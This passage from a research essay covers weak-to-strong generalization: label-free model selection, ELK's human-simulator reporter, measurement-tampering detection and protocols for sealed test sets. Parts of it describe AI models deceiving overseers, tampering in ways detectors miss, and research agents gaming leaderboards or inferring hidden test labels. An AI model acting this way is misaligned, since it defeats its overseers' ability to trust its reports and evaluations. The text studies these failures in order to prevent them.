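| Error of its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Gain from training on supervisor 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Error of supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Error of its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |
| Gain from training on supervisor 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Best weights for the two supervisors | 5/8 and 3/8 | 3/8 and 5/8 |

The last row applies if the user trains one student on a mixture of the labels, with weight w on supervisor 1 and 1 − w on supervisor 2. The student's output is then (4w − 2)u + z. Its error is 2 + (4w − 2.5)² in the first world and 2 + (4w − 1.5)² in the second, so the best w is 5/8 in the first world and 3/8 in the second.

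Without true labels, any procedure for deciding whether supervisor 1's student improves on supervisor 1 is wrong at least half the time in one of the two worlds. Any procedure for choosing the weights has an expected regret of at least 1/4 in one of them. A student trained on true labels would have an error of 1 in both worlds, lower than either supervisor's, so the ambiguity doesn't come from a student too weak to outperform its supervisors.

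Equal weights achieve the limit of 1/4. They give an error of 2.25 in both worlds, lower than the better supervisor's 3.25. So a user who can't find the best choice may still find a good compromise, although this one depends on knowing that only two truths are possible.

### Which facts are missing

Li and Cai also work out exactly what a user would need to know. For a supervisor with output g and a student with output s,

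gain = mean(g²) − mean(s²) − 2 · mean(f · (g − s))

We can compute the first two terms from unlabelled data. The last term depends on how the truth f relates to g − s, the part of the weak labels that the student didn't learn. For supervisor 1, that part is v, and the gain is 6 − 5 − 2 = −1 if v has a positive weight in f, or 6 − 5 + 2 = 3 if it has a negative weight.

The earlier formula for comparing two students depends instead on how the truth relates to the difference between their outputs. In the example, s₁ − s₂ is 4u, so the user would have to know whether the truth rises or falls with u.

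The general theorem uses the projection of the truth onto a set of functions, which is the weighted sum of those functions that is closest to the truth. Two possible truths give the same gain for every mixture of supervisors exactly when they have the same projection onto the unabsorbed parts. They give the same differences in error between students exactly when they have the same projection onto the differences between the students' outputs. With m supervisors, at most m − 1 numbers determine the second projection, so a modest trusted set can be enough to choose well.

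If the student fits the weak labels as closely as its features allow, the two projections have nothing in common, so learning one doesn't reveal the other. If a user knows that the student can represent the truth, the gain equals the misfit, which the user can measure without true labels. But the truth could still be either u/2 or −u/2, and the best weights would be 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other. So the user can be certain that weak training helps and still not know which student to keep.

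A rough limit on the part of the truth that the student can't represent can be enough to show whether training helps. If we use z, the average of the two supervisors, as a first guess at the truth, and the part the student can't represent has a root mean square of at most ρ, then the gain from supervisor 1 lies between 1 − 2ρ and 1 + 2ρ. The gain must therefore be positive if ρ is below 0.5. If ρ = 1, the range is −1 to 3, and the gains in the two worlds are its endpoints. The user has to get ρ from outside knowledge, because it can't be estimated from unlabelled data.

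Like the bound on the number of trusted labels, these results hold only for squared error and for linear learners whose settings don't depend on the labels. The proof relies on a mixture of labels producing the same mixture of students, which isn't true if the user retunes for each mixture or finetunes a whole language model.

The theorem therefore doesn't give the number of missing facts in most hyperparameter searches, but the ambiguity doesn't depend on linearity. For any kind of learner, if the truth changes but the weak labels stay fixed, every student stays the same. The formula for comparing two students also works for any two finished students with numerical outputs, including two checkpoints of one run.

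### When the data are sufficient but the method fails

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting where the usual methods don't find the truth, even though the data contain enough information to determine it.

They assume that a strong model contains several hidden concepts, or ways of answering, such as a helpful persona and an unhelpful one. Before finetuning, the model uses them in the wrong proportions. The weak labels reflect the right proportions, but the weak supervisor carries out each concept imperfectly. The goal is a model that uses the strong model's own versions of the concepts in the right proportions.

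A method is consistent if its result approaches this goal as the number of examples grows. Training on weak labels isn't consistent, because the student learns to reproduce the supervisor's imperfect labels. A user could also train on the strong model's original outputs and adjust their weight relative to the weak labels. But both sources are biased, and in general no weight removes the bias, so even oracle selection of the weight would not reach the truth in this setting.

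Label refinement isn't consistent either. In this method, the strong model uses some weak labels to write new ones. The weak labels help it infer which concept the user wants, but usually leave some probability on the others. Suppose the model starts with a 50% probability on each of two personas and is given a weak label that is three times as likely under the right one. By Bayes' rule, the right persona's probability rises to 75%. If the same happens on a million questions, about a quarter of the million new labels will come from the wrong persona.

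Somerstep and colleagues prove that an idealised procedure can do better:

1. Estimate the concepts from the strong model's own outputs.
2. Estimate their proportions from the weak labels.
3. Match each concept in the weak labels to the most similar one in the strong model.
4. Combine the strong versions of the concepts in the proportions found in the weak labels.

The proof requires that two different mixtures never produce the same data. It also requires each weak concept to be closer to its own strong version than to any other. The second condition could fail for an imitator, a strong model that has learned to predict its supervisor's labels. That prediction is itself a concept, and it may match the weak labels better than the truth does.

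In a small experiment, researchers taught GPT-4o-mini a persona using labels from four weaker models. They sorted the strong model's outputs into clusters and finetuned it on the cluster most similar to the weak data. This transferred the persona without reducing accuracy. Training on the weak data reduced accuracy, and refinement transferred the persona only partly. Personas differ in style, so they are probably easier to tell apart than a true answer and a plausible human mistake. The researchers say the procedure may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

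### Independent errors and known training rules

Theories in which the student beats its supervisor avoid the two-worlds argument by assuming the student has an advantage. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds three such advantages in earlier work: greater capacity, heavier or different regularisation, and early stopping. Regularisation and early stopping keep the student from fitting part of the weak labels, which helps only if that part is mostly error. A user without true labels needs a reason to believe that it is mostly error in their task.

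One possible reason is that different supervisors make unrelated mistakes. Li and Cai show that the condition that matters for choosing among students is that each supervisor's errors are uncorrelated with the outputs of the students trained on the other supervisors; ordinary independence isn't enough. If this holds and there are at least three supervisors, unlabelled data determine every comparison between students except for one overall scale. The scale stays unknown because doubling the truth and halving each supervisor's dependence on it would leave their labels unchanged.

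Even if a supervisor's error is independent of the truth in the ordinary sense, the error can become correlated with the truth when a student learns it. For example, suppose the truth and the error are unrelated patterns, and the student's only feature is their sum. The student then can't learn the error without also learning some of the truth.

The four-model check described earlier can refute independence but can't confirm it, because it misses errors that all the supervisors share.

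Knowing how each supervisor learned also narrows the possibilities. If a supervisor is the best fit to the truth using certain features, its outputs reveal as much of the truth as those features can express. Only the part that no supervisor's features can express stays hidden. Li and Cai prove that the user can then compare all the students if and only if the students' outputs have the same component in that hidden part.

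This condition can fail even when every supervisor has learned perfectly. Suppose the truth is either u + v + 2z or u + v − 2z. Supervisor 1 can use only u and outputs u, while supervisor 2 can use only v and outputs v. Each has an error of 5 in either case. The student has a single feature, u − v + 2z. It learns to output one sixth of that feature when trained on supervisor 1 and minus one sixth of it when trained on supervisor 2. The first student's error is about 4.8 if the truth contains +2z and 7.5 if it contains −2z, and the second student's errors are the reverse. A user who knew exactly how both supervisors learned and how accurate they were still couldn't tell which student was better.

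A developer can look up the training procedure for a small supervisor model, but a human supervisor has no such procedure. Even finetuning a language model doesn't follow an exact equation like the ones in the theorem.

### Is the truth simpler than the supervisor's opinion?

A user might hope that training favours the truth because it is simpler or more salient (more prominent in what the student already represents). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, examine this hope with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what a camera there will show. People then train an added part of the model, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using scenes simple enough for people to judge.

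The resulting reporter could be a direct translator, which puts what the AI has worked out about the vault into human terms, or a human simulator, which works out what a person would conclude from the video. If somebody steals the diamond and fakes the camera feed, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

If people label every training scene correctly, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training loss. If people make a mistake, the simulator has the lower loss because it reproduces the mistake. Validation on more human labels would favour it for the same reason.

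Preferring simple reporters would help if the translator were simpler than the simulator. But a very capable AI might represent the vault in ways that are hard to translate, while predicting a person's answer stays about as hard as before. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, from a contest for solutions to this problem, considers cases in which the simulator is much simpler and faster. It discusses rewarding reporters whose answers are more sensitive to the AI's internal state. However, a reporter could get this reward without being any more honest, by using that state as a source of random numbers to pick any story consistent with the video and answering accordingly.

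Without true labels, a user can measure how easily a student learns to predict the supervisor, but not how easily it learns the truth. Experiments with known answers show that the truth isn't always easier to learn. Besides their test with political statements, Canavan and colleagues asked Llama models whether comments from a news site had a particular property. Most label-free methods did well when the property was toxicity, but poorly when it was something else and toxicity was the distraction.

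### Consistency and recognisable errors

Consistency, unlike salience, can be observed without true labels, but an imitator can be as consistent as the person it imitates. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* describes a test in which five people judged which of two blog posts a man had written. Their labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. A student that copied their labels exactly would pass the same consistency checks.

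Asking many related questions helps only if it rules out one of the possible worlds, for instance by connecting a disputed answer to something the user can verify. Without such a connection, a consistent set of wrong answers can go undetected however many questions are asked, as the critique of contrast-consistent search shows. *Measurement tampering detection as a special case of weak-to-strong generalization* argues that neither confidence nor consistency is enough if a model represents what people think more prominently than what is true, and it considers that kind of representation very likely in models pretrained on human text.

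Instead, the post proposes looking for errors with a recognisable cause. It considers supervisors who rely on measurements, such as a camera feed or a set of software tests, that would be sufficient if nobody interfered with them. Errors then come only from tampering, and failed attempts at tampering may leave evidence. Tampering can also change why the measurements agree. A camera and a weight sensor normally agree because the diamond is there, but after a theft they might agree because something altered both. If a model has learned to predict the measurements, its internal activations may show the difference.

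This gives the user more to go on than a general hope that truth is salient, but the user still has to know that the task has this structure. The post acknowledges that it has no precise definition for deciding whether a given dataset has it. A reader also objected that training an AI against a tampering detector rewards it for tampering in ways the detector misses. The post expresses hope that a detector based on the model's internals would keep up as models improve. Picking the candidate with the best detector score carries a milder version of the same risk, since a search over many candidates can select one whose tampering the detector misses.

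Knowing where ordinary mistakes occur may not be enough to tell the two students apart. On yes-or-no questions, a user who knew exactly which weak labels were wrong could flip them to get the true answers. But if the user knows only that the supervisor is right half the time on a certain kind of question, the labels on those questions favour neither student. The filter that Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained on internal activations gets closer to identifying individual errors, but it needs true labels to learn what errors look like. The user must also assume that errors look the same on the new task, and can't check this without true labels.

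### Do pretrained models resist copying errors?

The best reason for optimism comes from OpenAI's original weak-to-strong experiments. Larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones, even though they had more capacity to learn them, the training objective rewarded copying, and the comparison used no early stopping. The researchers suggest that pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least with limited finetuning data. They point to similar findings in distillation, where a model trained to match another's outputs often can't match them closely even when it is large enough to do so.

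A further experiment suggests that weak training brings out information the student already contains. On a subset of the language tasks, a linear probe trained on true labels averaged 72% accuracy using the untouched model's features, compared with 82% for finetuning the whole model on true labels. The same kind of probe reached 78% using the features of a model first finetuned on weak labels. This was noticeably better than the weakly trained student's own answers, so the student's features held information about the true labels that its answers didn't reflect.

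If the supervisor's errors are hard to copy and the truth is easy to learn, a student that disagrees with its supervisor will usually be right, and World 2 is more likely. The researchers needed true labels for both findings, so a user who relies on them assumes that the new task and supervisor are similar to those in the research.

Students pretrained on human text may be good at predicting human mistakes. If the supervisors are human, a more capable student might therefore copy their errors more easily, which would reverse the trend with student size.

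Such a reversal could also make a selection rule that once worked harmful. If a student learns human errors before it has finished learning the task, most of its remaining disagreements with the supervisor will be its own mistakes. A rule that favours disagreement would then pick the less accurate student. OpenAI's researchers proposed looking for this difference by having eight- or nine-year-old children supervise today's strongest models on questions whose answers adults know.

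## How should a weak-to-strong experiment choose and report its settings?

Every label-free selection rule can fail, so readers of a weak-to-strong experiment need to know which rule the researcher used to choose the student and how much accuracy that choice lost. The researcher can measure the lost accuracy with true labels, provided those labels didn't influence the choice.

### A protocol in five steps

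1. Declare what information each choice used. This includes the stopping point, the loss weights, defaults taken from someone else's code, and data preparation such as balancing the classes. A single choice that relied on true labels can put the whole procedure out of reach for a user who has none.
2. Write down the search space, the number of trials and the selection rule before scoring any student on the final tasks. Otherwise it is easy to keep widening the search or changing the rule until the score improves. The written rule should also cover ties and failed runs.
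3. Develop on some tasks and seal the true labels of the others. A real user may also have labelled tasks to develop on, but not the one they care about. Related datasets belong on the same side. Four of the 22 language datasets that Burns and colleagues used come from one collection, ETHICS, so settings tuned on one of the four may suit the other three better than they would suit a new task.
4. Give every baseline, including plain finetuning, the same budget and the same rule, and repeat the whole search with new random choices. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that error bars often cover only the random seeds. They then miss the possibility that one method won because its search happened to find good settings.
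5. Record which student each rule picked, then open the sealed labels once. At that point the researcher can score every student, which gives the selection regret and the oracle result without affecting any choice. If the scores lead to a change in the method, these tasks become development tasks and the new version needs fresh sealed ones.

The development tasks should include some on which selection is likely to go wrong. *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserved one environment only for choosing models. In some experiments, that environment contained a misleading pattern whose strength was between its strengths in the training and test environments. A weak-to-strong researcher could develop with supervisors whose errors are moderately easy to copy, and hold back tasks with errors that are even easier to copy for the final test.

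### Expected best score by search budget

A method that needs 50 trials to find good settings is less useful than one that needs five, but a single best score hides the difference. Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, propose reporting the best score a user should expect from n trials, for every n up to the number actually run. For random search, the estimate needs no extra training:

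expected best of n = Σ v · [P(V ≤ v)ⁿ − P(V < v)ⁿ]

The sum runs over the scores v that the trials produced, and P(V ≤ v) is the share of trials that scored v or less. Raising that share to the power n gives the chance that n random trials all score v or less, so the bracket is the chance that the best of them scores exactly v.

Suppose five trials give accuracies of 70%, 74%, 76%, 78% and 82%. The expected best of one trial is their mean, 76%. The expected best of two trials is 78.2%, the average of the five scores weighted by 1/25, 3/25, 5/25, 7/25 and 9/25.

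The formula allows the same trial to come up more than once, so it gives 80.5% for five trials even though the best of the five scored 82%. *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) shows that this estimate is biased and derives an unbiased one. The unbiased estimate averages over sets of different trials, and gives 78.8% for two trials and 82% for five. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) adds confidence bands, which are exact for the median best score if scores vary continuously, but wider than necessary for the mean.

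On true labels, this curve describes an oracle. A weak-to-strong user gets the accuracy of whichever student their rule picks, so the calculation needs a small change. Sort the B students from lowest to highest by the rule's own score, and let aᵢ be the true accuracy of the i-th:

expected accuracy of the student picked = Σ aᵢ · [(i/B)ⁿ − ((i − 1)/B)ⁿ]

Suppose that weak-label validation puts the same five students in the order 70%, 76%, 82%, 78%, 74%, with the 74% student on top because it imitates the supervisor most closely:

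| Trials | Expected accuracy, oracle selection | Expected accuracy, weak-label validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 78.2% | 76.8% |
| 3 | 79.4% | 76.5% |
| 5 | 80.5% | 75.6% |

When weak labels are used for validation, a longer hyperparameter search eventually hurts performance, because a larger pool of candidates is more likely to include a model that reproduces the weak supervisor's errors. If a paper reported only the oracle curve, where settings are selected with ground-truth labels, readers would conclude that the longest search is best.

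The best-scoring method can also change with the number of hyperparameter trials. When Dodge and colleagues classified film reviews by sentiment, logistic regression had a higher expected score than a neural network with fewer than 10 trials, but a lower one with more. Few papers reported enough for readers to notice such a reversal. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, 74% gave at least some of the best settings, but only 10% gave the number of trials and 8% gave the ranges searched.

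Giving each method the same number of trials doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. Dodge and colleagues note that researchers may already know good hyperparameter ranges for a familiar method, and that one trial may take far longer for one method than for another. They therefore recommend reporting the ranges and running times as well as the number of trials.

### How repeated scoring wears out a test set

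The protocol opens the sealed labels once because each score reveals something about them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, demonstrate this with an attack on a competition leaderboard that requires no knowledge of the task:

1. Submit many sets of random yes-or-no answers.
2. Keep the sets that score at least 50%.
3. Answer each question by majority vote among the sets kept.

Each set that survives agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. By a rough calculation, after 500 submissions to a leaderboard with 4,000 questions, the final submission would appear about 58% accurate but be right only half the time on new questions. Picking the best of the 500 random sets would give an apparent accuracy of only about 52.4%. The attack inflates the score more because its final submission depends on the earlier scores.

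The Ladder limits how much submitters can learn from each score. It releases a new submission's score, rounded to a multiple of a set margin, only if the score beats the best one released so far by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 1 point, submissions that score 78.0%, 78.6%, 77.2% and 79.3% would receive 78%, 78%, 78% and 79%. Changing one answer in 5,000 moves the true score by only 0.02 points, so the trick Anthropic's agents used to infer test labels would usually reveal nothing.

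Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n test questions, the error in the best score is at most proportional to (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), whereas when exact scores are reported, the error can grow like √(k/n). With 5,000 questions, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the first expression by about 1.1 and the second by ten.

Another version sets its own margin, equal to the estimated standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. For two students that disagree on 10% of 5,000 questions, the margin is about 0.45 percentage points. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-rating competition, this version produced nearly the same ranking as exact scores.

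Several AI agents working on one problem should share a single Ladder. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when a participant has several accounts, the number of test questions needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of accounts.

*What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) tested a stricter version on AI research agents, telling them only whether each model beat the previous best. On all eight datasets, these agents did as well on unseen data as agents that saw full scores, or slightly better. With 50 submissions, at most seven improvements and 5,000 validation examples, the basic bound guarantees with 95% confidence that the first score is within 2.4 points of the truth and the seventh within 4.7. The seventh is less certain because many more sequences of answers could have led to it. The actual gaps between validation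 and unseen data were at most 1.9 points on the five classification datasets. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies a similar idea to agents that keep modifying themselves, dividing the permitted error rate among all possible histories of accepted and rejected changes.

These tools keep the final score accurate after repeated evaluations, but they only partly solve the problem for weak-to-strong research because every released score still lets true labels guide the search. A researcher could use the Ladder to keep development tasks reliable through more evaluations. Using it to choose students on a sealed task would still be oracle selection, even though the reported score would be more trustworthy.

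### A results table with one row per rule

Once the sealed labels are open, the researcher can apply every selection rule to the same pool of students, so comparing rules requires no further training. In this invented example, the supervisor is 70% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. The researcher ran the whole search five times with new seeds, and the spread is the standard deviation of accuracy over those five runs:

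| Selection rule | Accuracy | PGR | Selection regret | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint, default settings | 76.0% | 0.30 | 6.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Random student from the pool | 76.4% | 0.32 | 5.6 points | 2.6 points |
| Weak-label validation | 77.0% | 0.35 | 5.0 points | 0.8 points |
| Label-free score (consistency when responses swap places) | 78.0% | 0.40 | 4.0 points | 3.5 points |
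| Trusted set of 100 labels | 80.4% | 0.52 | 1.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Oracle selection | 82.0% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.9 points |

The training method can produce a student that scores 82%, but a user without true labels wouldn't know how to find it. Weak-label validation gained 0.6 of the 5.6 points between a random choice and the oracle, and the trusted set gained 4.0. A user could therefore expect a PGR of about 0.35 with weak labels alone, or 0.52 if they can verify 100 answers.

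The spread indicates which differences are likely to be real. If the rows vary independently, the 1-point lead of weak-label validation over the last checkpoint has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so it could easily be chance. The trusted set's 3.4-point lead over weak-label validation is about five standard errors. The label-free score has a better average than weak-label validation, but its spread is 3.5 points, so a user who trains once would end up below 76% more than a quarter of the time. A small spread doesn't prove that a rule is good, since weak-label validation may reliably pick students that copy the supervisor.

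A paper that compares two training methods should print this table for each and compare them row by row. Burns and colleagues set a partial precedent with a chart of PGR, with error bars, for the best checkpoint, the checkpoint chosen with weak labels, and the last checkpoint.

The trusted-set row should state how the user uses the labels. Some users may care more about being sure that a setting meets a required standard than about getting the best average. *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) describes how to guarantee this by combining a few true labels with many automatic ones, which are biased when used alone. However, using weak labels as the automatic ones may not greatly reduce the number of true labels needed, for the same reason that weak labels did little to sharpen the accuracy estimates for Students A and B.

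### Should papers publish oracle results?

Reporting oracle results alongside realistic ones separates two kinds of failure. If even selecting with ground-truth labels yields no good student, the training method needs work. If it yields one that the realistic rules don't select, the selection rule needs work. The gap also shows how much a better rule could improve the student. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) uses the difference between oracle and ordinary selection to measure how much test information may have leaked into a result.

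The objection is that readers remember the highest number and later papers compare against it. The clinical framework uses only selection rules that don't need the test environment, on the grounds that assuming access to it is unrealistic.

"Upper bound" is also the wrong name for oracle results. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that theirs could be too optimistic, because selection used the test domain, or too pessimistic, because the limit on queries reduced the number of settings tried. They add that without a limit, one could train on the test domain's labels. *WOODS* (2022), a benchmark for time series, allows its oracle rules one query per training run.

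Publishing oracle results seems right if they appear below the realistic ones, with the number of queries, and stay out of the abstract. They would also be more informative if the oracle had to choose one setting for all the sealed tasks. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* likewise recommends several test domains because fitting all of them at once is harder than fitting one. In the earlier invented table of confidence-loss weights, choosing the best weight separately for each of the four tasks gives an average accuracy of 79.0%, while the best single weight gives 77.5%. Getting the extra 1.5 points requires true labels for each task.

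### Is it acceptable to develop methods with true labels?

Whoever developed the confidence loss probably checked it against true labels. Some researchers go further and use labels from the target task to choose settings. *Selective Prediction Forgetting for Adaptation of Weakly Supervised Localization of Histology Images* (2026) adapts models without target labels, but chooses hyperparameters and checkpoints on a separate labelled validation split and uses the test set only for the final evaluation. It cites work in which researchers labelled 300 target examples by hand for validation.

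In weak-to-strong research, that design could support the claim that a method works well when tuned with 300 true labels, but not that a user with only weak labels would get the same result.

Evidence on benchmark reuse doesn't settle this dispute, because the studies don't test whether anyone could have found the same settings without the labels. Bertran and colleagues review studies in which researchers built new test sets for popular image benchmarks and found that improvements on the old sets largely carried over. A study of more than 100 Kaggle competitions found little sign of substantial overfitting. So repeated scoring may inflate results less than the worst-case theory allows.

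It is therefore reasonable to use true labels on the development tasks, provided that the final choice on the sealed tasks is blind and that the sealed tasks differ from the development tasks about as much as the intended use does. The choice is only partly blind if somebody designed the candidate settings around the same dataset.

A weak-to-strong team could also ask a colleague to retrain the winning student from a short written recipe with a new seed. This would expose a lucky seed, but not hyperparameters chosen using true labels. Bertran and colleagues tested a similar check on 102 models, built by agents that had direct access to validation data and were told to maximise the score by any means. Of these models, 38 scored more than 10% better on validation than on unseen data. They then gave a fresh agent the training data and a description of each method, at most 128 tokens long. The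 fresh agent could not reproduce the validation score of any of those 38 models, but it reproduced the scores of 58 of the other 64.

### What a sealed design costs

Comparing four methods on ten sealed tasks, with 20 settings per method and three repetitions of each setting, requires 4 × 10 × 20 × 3 = 2,400 trained students, not counting any trained during development. This may be impossible for large models.

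Estimating regret requires a full pool of students, but testing frozen settings requires only one setting per method. The researcher could train all 20 settings on three of the sealed tasks and only the frozen settings on the other seven, which takes 720 + 84 = 804 students. The regret estimates would then come from only three tasks. Tuning on small models, as Burns and colleagues did, saves more compute but assumes that the settings carry over to larger models.

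Dodge and colleagues suggest another way to save compute. If a method with a small search budget beats one with a large budget, giving the first method more trials won't overturn the result. A researcher could therefore run fewer trials for a new method that needs a lot of compute than for a baseline that needs little. In weak-to-strong training, this works only if more searching doesn't lower the accuracy of the selected student. The table of search budgets shows that it can when weak labels are used for validation.

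Sealing data for a final test also leaves less for development. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), on self-improving agents, describes freezing a test split at the start and releasing only its overall pass rate. Most of its held-out sets had four to eight cases, so one case changed the result by 12 to 25 percentage points and the score could reveal little except gross failure. The developers don't hold out any cases from collections of fewer than 20. Weak-to-strong datasets usually have enough questions, but a study with only three tasks has too few tasks. Sealing one leaves two for development and provides only a single test of whether the settings transfer.
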